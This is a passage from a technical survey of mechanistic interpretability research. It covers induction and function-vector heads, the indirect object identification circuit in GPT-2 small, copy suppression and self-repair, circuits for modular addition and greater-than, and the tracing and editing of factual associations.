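The altered model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers a model has to generate rather than copy, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure that the right answer didn't appear among the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, so the ordinary model had evidently been copying some of its answers. The altered model showed no sudden transition, and only one of its heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Both models were weak at many of the tasks. The main comparison used one training run of each, though two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

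The original claim holds only in a narrower form. Induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models, and they help larger models predict later tokens, especially in repetitive text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports the claim about later tokens in models that gained layers during training or reuse some of their layers. Ablating induction heads did more damage at later token positions, whereas the damage from ablating function-vector heads levelled off. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot tasks.

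One could defend the 2022 hypothesis by treating function-vector heads as an abstract kind of induction head. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables, and argues that their outputs can be regarded as function vectors. But if "induction" covers any head that matches and continues something similar, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

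### How the heads form

In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help the function-vector mechanism develop. If so, weak induction is enough, because function-vector heads also developed in Şahin and colleagues' altered model, which had only weak induction.

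Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, explain why induction might arrive later than simple memorisation. A model can learn that "Turing" usually follows "Alan", or it can check which surname followed "Alan" earlier in the text. The memorised pair is quicker to learn, and once it works, it removes most of the pressure to learn induction. If $f_r$ is the fraction of queries about rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token breaks its usual association, the training signal for induction shrinks to

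$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its original strength. With both at 10%, that is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or about a fifth. Repetition works in the other direction, since a relevant pair that appears three times in a long context gives roughly three times the signal. The proofs assume idealised attention-only models and artificial data, so they explain the direction of these effects better than their size in real training.

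Training often produces more induction heads than a task requires. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) removed the strongest induction head from a small two-layer model, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. Accuracy was about the same when they kept that head and removed the others in its layer. Testing the head only by removing it would therefore have wrongly suggested that it did nothing.

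Fittschen and colleagues avoided this problem by transplanting the circuit. They trained a 12-layer, 127-million-parameter model on 100 million words of English, then copied its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an untrained model with a new vocabulary. After 30 million words of further training, this model had 79% of the complete pretrained model's advantage over a model with no pretraining. Copying the first layer with six random heads instead gave 37%. Randomising the circuit in the pretrained model left only 6% of the advantage. A circuit with weights set by hand gave 102%, so the benefit came from what the circuit does, not from knowledge of English in its weights. The advantage shrank quickly once the model with no pretraining had formed its own induction heads.

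The transplant also showed that the circuit extends beyond the two heads. The previous-token heads needed a constant vector from the first MLP layer. When the researchers set that layer's output to zero, one such head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also traced part of an induction circuit through MLP layers.

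The location of induction heads varies between models. Fittschen and colleagues trained three models from the same random weights but with different embeddings, data order and tokenisers, and the models had no induction head in common. The mechanism itself recurs across models, even in unfamiliar architectures. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports it in six small diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Their induction circuit has two branches, one through previous-token heads and one through next-token heads.

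### Chains of several lookups

An induction head performs one lookup, but two-hop induction requires a model to chain two. Given "B C … A B … A", the model must find that B followed A, then that C followed B, and answer C. An induction head at the second B could retrieve C, and a head in a later layer could then copy C to the final A. Alternatively, heads at the final A could retrieve B and use it as the query for a second lookup.

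Musat and colleagues trained five-layer attention-only models on this task and found two different circuits. They rewrote the weights as a sum of elementary actions, such as "attend to the previous position", and deleted those that did not affect performance. The circuits contained a few actions beyond the minimum, which raised accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. An analysis that treats whole heads as nodes would miss these extra actions.

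Longer chains need few extra layers, because two one-step lookups combine into a two-step lookup, two of those into a four-step one, and so on. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that the required depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and their trained models closely followed this pattern. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tested chains of 32 steps and found that models which run the same layers repeatedly beat shallow ones. That result comes from a single training run and doesn't show which circuit the models use.

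All of these models were trained on the chaining task itself. Ordinary pretraining seems to teach it much less readily. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a person's birth year when they had to find it through someone born in the same year, without writing out the intermediate step. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. A clean two-hop circuit in a specially trained model is therefore weak evidence that general language models contain one.

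## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to explain a complete piece of language behaviour in an ordinary pretrained model, GPT-2 small. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. The paper calls this task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda counted the result as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model at the time.

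Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right one 99.3% of the time. This standard is lenient because the right name only has to be more probable than the other name. Its average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run.

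A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

### Path patching

Activation patching lets every later part of the model respond to the change, so it can't show whether a head acts on the output directly or by influencing other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It limits the change to the path from one part, the sender, to another, the receiver. The method compares an original prompt with a new one in which three unrelated names replace "Mary", "John" and "John", so that no name repeats. It takes four runs:

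1. Run the model on the new prompt and save its activations.
2. Do the same with the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt, while holding every other head at its original output. Record what the receiver computes under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

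The third run holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every path through them. It still recomputes the MLP layers, so a path that counts as direct may pass through some of them.

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference directly and also changes a later head's query, causing that head to add another 2. Activation patching of the first head lowers the logit difference by 3. Path patching from the first head to the logits lowers it by 1, and path patching from the first head to the later head's query lowers it by 2. Because path patching separates these effects, an analyst can first find the heads that act directly on the logits, then work backwards to the heads that act on those.

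To remove heads altogether, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. Averages over the IOI prompts would have preserved useful information, because one name occurs twice in every IOI prompt.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The table lists the seven classes of heads in the circuit. "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

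| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
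| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The researchers started from the logits. The three heads with the largest positive direct effect put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

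The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid a particular name, "John", or a particular place in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name, but its first occurrence has moved, so only the position signal is wrong. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the positions and removes the token signal. Across six combinations, the logit difference was approximately

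$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and *T* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With only the position inverted, the measured difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore communicate mostly by pointing to a place. Adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the pointer encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

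Duplicate-token heads find the earlier "John" directly, and induction heads find it with the help of previous-token heads. Altering the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Induction heads would usually predict "went", the word that followed "John" last time, but here, unexpectedly, later heads use their output to locate the earlier "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode the position, or confirm the mechanism in the weights.

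They also left the MLP layers out of the analysis. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without these MLP layers, and what the layers contribute is still unexplained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit. They run *C* by mean-ablating every head outside it and keeping the real output of each head inside it only at the position where that head is supposed to act.

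**Faithfulness** requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score, *F*(*M*) = 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. The first circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But removing it from the full model leaves the second, which still scores 4, while removing it from the proposed circuit leaves nothing. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set *K* of parts in the circuit, the incompleteness score

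$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\rvert$$

should be small, where the backslash means "without". Nobody can test every subset of 26 heads, so the researchers tried random sets, whole classes, and sets that a greedy search built up to make the score as large as possible. The random sets and whole classes gave low scores. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the test. (It is a coincidence that the faithfulness result was also 87%.) One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers couldn't explain what such mixed sets reveal about the missing parts.

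**Minimality** requires every head to matter. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a substantial difference:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\rvert.$$

Every head passed, but the lowest scores were only about 1% of the original logit difference. The criterion is also lenient, because the researcher chooses *K*. Backup name movers pass only because *K* includes the regular name movers, so their scores show that they matter when those heads are removed.

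A simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no negative or backup name movers, shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, less than the 26-head circuit did, but removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them showed that it was incomplete. Researchers still seldom use the completeness test. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the test's complexity and the resources it requires. Faithfulness remains the usual measure, but in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn that it depends on the type of ablation.

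### Negative name movers and copy suppression

The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer, which is puzzling. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid large losses when the model is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function.

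After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love", because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI prompts it also lowers the logit of "Mary", which the name movers are already predicting from earlier in the sentence, so the head looked harmful when studied only on that task, even though it is useful on other text.

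The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that same token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only the part of its output that lowers the attended token's logit, and only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. This disturbed the model's predictions 76.9% less than removing the head's direct effect entirely. The result is unusually broad for a language-model component because it covers ordinary text, not just one task. The account still doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

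Copy suppression may also explain part of the hedging. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect rather than the reason such heads develop.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these behave much like regular name movers, and the others are more varied (one mostly attends to "John" and copies it). Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

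McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour at Google DeepMind in a 7-billion-parameter model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit, then ablated the layer and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution when an earlier one was ablated, which they called the Hydra effect.

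Late MLP layers also compensated for the ablation. They normally lower the logit of the leading token, but they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. If that layer had been adding 2 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6, so an analyst who relied on ablation would seriously underestimate the layer's effect.

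This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network and so favours robust networks.

Copy suppression accounts for some of the self-repair in the IOI circuit. When the name movers are removed, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative name movers have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads to the two negative name movers. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more and copy it.

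The word "repair" suggests that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts follow the same rule all the time. They varied an upstream signal gradually, using a dose $\lambda$ that is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes the two contrasting prompts, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite prompt. A downstream part's contribution to the answer was close to a straight line:

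$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A part whose own contribution is 0.2 and whose $\gamma$ is −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the normal run, which works against the answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes 0.2, and at −1 it contributes 0.7. The same rule produces all three values, although the part appears to compensate as the dose falls.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of four larger models on true-or-false questions. In these tests, lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of the range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the rule, all with negative $\gamma$, which agrees well with the account of copy suppression. The other three did not, and a linear response doesn't explain why training produces so many parts that oppose the answer.

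### Prompts outside the templates

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the standard prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

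When both names were repeated, the model did worse, as the circuit predicted, but not as badly as the three-step procedure implies. That procedure would discard both names and have nothing left to output, yet the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of cases. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and something unidentified still favoured "Mary". According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues tested other variants of the prompt and found that the model reused the circuit with additional input connections. The original graph is therefore a good account of how the model handles the templates, but only part of the mechanism it uses outside them.

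### Reuse in another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The IOI circuit would matter less if models had a different circuit for every task. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 medium, after first confirming that it has a similar IOI circuit. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the negative mover head in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose the other name.

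Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Both circuits use heads that detect a repetition and heads that copy the answer. They differ mainly in the middle, where IOI uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while Colored Objects uses three "content gatherer" heads to collect information about the object in question. The 78% figure depends on the cut-off, here the top 2% of heads at each stage, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

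GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This gain is weaker evidence than the effect on the mover heads, because the experimenters had to know the answer to choose which colours to target. Changing only the inhibition heads made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and roughly tripled the mover heads' contribution to the answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

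### Other models and stages of training

Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuit through training in the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots spanning 300 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task or just before. Some heads later lost their functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task.

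To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much of the effect passed through each expected connection, such as the one from S-inhibition heads to name movers. The shares stayed fairly stable, mostly above 50%, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though some details differed. The smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and copy suppression helped the Pythia models because it lowered the logit of the repeated name. The evidence that the algorithm recurs is stronger than the evidence that the same heads do, but it comes from one model family, and the test covered only connections already known from GPT-2.

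*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that another group had trained identically except for the random seed. It searched for the smallest set of heads that reached 0.9 on a sufficiency score. In GPT-2 small, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, the five other models needed two or three heads and GPT-2 small needed four. S-inhibition heads still depend on the rest of the circuit, because they get their information from earlier heads and act through later ones.

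Newer models seem to hold the relevant information in the same places as GPT-2. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for small sets of directions that control the answer in three sizes of GPT-2 and in versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen. Removing these directions at both the repeated name and the final token left every model close to chance at telling the two names apart. In five of the six models, removing them at only one of these positions left much of the ability intact. This is consistent with information moving from the second "John" to the final "to", but doesn't show that the newer models use the same classes of heads.

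IOI has also become a standard test for automatic methods. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses no corrupted prompts, and the ten heads it ranks highest all belong to the known circuit. IOI is a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because the circuit is so well known that they may already know the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, described the main classes of heads but wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic.

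## Circuits for arithmetic, facts and multiple choice

The IOI circuit mostly moves names from one position to another, and Wang and colleagues left its MLP layers unexplained. Arithmetic and factual recall depend much more on MLP layers, because the answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt. Researchers have explained one such computation almost completely, in a tiny model trained only for that task. In general-purpose language models, they have usually found which parts matter and what information passes between them, but not how the neurons compute the answer.

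### Modular addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network places each number on a circle. For a modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding of *a* supplies $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and the attention and MLP layers combine the values for the two inputs:

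$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The output weights then compute a score for every candidate answer *c*:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This last step is linear, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed weights. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The network repeats the calculation for several values of *k* and adds the scores.

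For example, with a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 = 2:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 0.69 higher than the closest wrong answers with one frequency, and 2.5 higher than every wrong answer with two. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. With a modulus of 113, the closest wrong answer on any single frequency scores only about 0.0015 less than the right one. The trained network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, an answer that was off by one would score about −2, compared with 5 for the right answer, though some other wrong answers would come closer.

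The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%.

The circuit also explained grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on examples outside the training data. The network quickly memorised its training pairs but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers found that the circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution that had been interfering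 with the circuit. The researchers had to know the final circuit to measure its growth, and their measures can't predict when a jump will happen. The method is also narrow. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other group operations, points out that Fourier transforms (the tool for splitting a signal into frequencies) are specific to modular addition.

### The pizza algorithm

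A small change in architecture can produce a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two models on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it always gave both inputs equal weight. It also placed numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint of the two points and worked out which slice of the disc it fell in, hence "Pizza". Its scores follow

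$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. With the embeddings reduced to one circle, the Pizza model was right 32.8% of the time. With three circles, it was right 91.4% of the time, and the Clock model 100%. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza model's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

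Zhong and colleagues then trained many models with varying amounts of attention. Models with more attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider models needed more attention before they switched to it. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of models with two to four layers. The algorithms in the rest are largely unexplained. Reverse engineering one network is therefore weak evidence of what a similar network will learn, even if both get every answer right.

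*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. In both, each cluster of neurons favours a different set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The paper compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. The shared description helps in comparing networks, but it doesn't predict that one of the algorithms does poorly on opposite numbers. The trigonometric mechanism also occurs outside these small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images.

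### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) scored GPT-2 small by the total probability of valid two-digit endings minus that of invalid ones. This difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

They searched for the circuit with path patching, using a second prompt in which the start year ended in 01. Almost any ending is valid after 1701, so a component that receives this input no longer specifically favours years above 32. The circuit they found has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and MLPs 8 to 11. The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the final position. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of larger numbers, while MLP 11 mainly raises those of about the next 50 years. MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the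 other three MLPs.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues sent the real prompt through its connections and the 01 prompt through the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, just under 90% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

It is less clear how the MLPs make the comparison. A single neuron can't make it alone, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of logits, while the right pattern changes shape with the start year. Together, the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons produce a rough cut-off. The start years are also arranged in order in the MLPs' input, much as numbers are on the circles in the modular-addition networks. But removing the dimensions that showed this order barely affected the score, so the model may not depend on them.

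The circuit carries over to some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on prompts about events that "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY is any two digits, and 88.9% on price ranges. On number sequences it recovered only 67.8%, because the model also used another MLP layer and two more heads. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit when it shouldn't. If a prompt says that a war ended in 1732 and started in "17", the model still predicts a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability, since the MLPs could just be storing which numbers come after each start year.

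### Two accounts of ordinary addition

Larger language models can add ordinary numbers, and two studies give conflicting explanations of how. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use a version of the Clock. They found that models represent a number as a helix, which combines circles with a line that tracks the number's size. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b* from the helices for *a* and *b*. Layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, then turn the new helix into logits. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters matched the activations at the final token better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. Two other models also represented the sum as a helix.

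Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern and promote the answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 30 of their model most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and they classify it as a detector of results from 4 to 6. For a sum such as 32 + 13, one neuron might promote numbers in the forties and another might promote numbers ending in 5, so that only 45 gets support from both. The model would not need to represent the sum before these neurons act.

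The accounts may partly overlap. A neuron that reads the sum from a helix would also respond to results in a certain range or with a certain last digit, so it could look like a heuristic. The accounts still differ on whether the model first calculates the sum in a general way. A helix for *a* + *b* is good evidence that it does, but not that it uses the Clock, because the Pizza also produces sines and cosines of *a* + *b*. One could tell the Clock from the Pizza by checking whether the signal weakens when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of a circle.

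### Tracing and editing a fact

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to retrieve that fact from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied this retrieval in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) using a form of activation patching they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", then restored hidden states to their uncorrupted values and measured how much of the answer's probability each one recovered.

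Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts when they process the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the final position. Zhang and Nanda later found that noise exaggerates the peak in the middle layers, so the location is less certain than these averages suggest.

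They tested the idea by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The second weight matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, turns a pattern of neuron activations *k* into an output *Wk*. ROME takes the pattern *k*\* that the subject produces, searches for an output *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

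Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, and including it limits unwanted changes to other stored associations.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every original prompt and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. But an edit works in only one direction, so changing where the Space Needle is doesn't change which landmark the model associates with Seattle. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME scored much lower on such reversals and on synonyms than on the original statement. The paper suggests that the edits alter brittle word patterns rather than knowledge in any fuller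 sense.

A successful edit doesn't confirm where a fact was stored, either. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and compared each fact's tracing effect with the success of editing it. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Meng and colleagues had seen tracing and editing agree, but had compared averages over many facts.

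Edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This near-uniform success is also the main reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit can presumably override a fact that other layers supply. Hase and colleagues also made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to restore the true answer. Tracing then predicted editing success somewhat, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

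### How the model retrieves an attribute

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the retrieval itself in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked attention from the final position to chosen words over several neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple", they describe three steps:

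1. Early MLP layers add many associations to the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the logit lens shows "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". Zeroing these layers in GPT-2 XL cut the share of related words among the top 50 by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position. Blocking this flow lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%.
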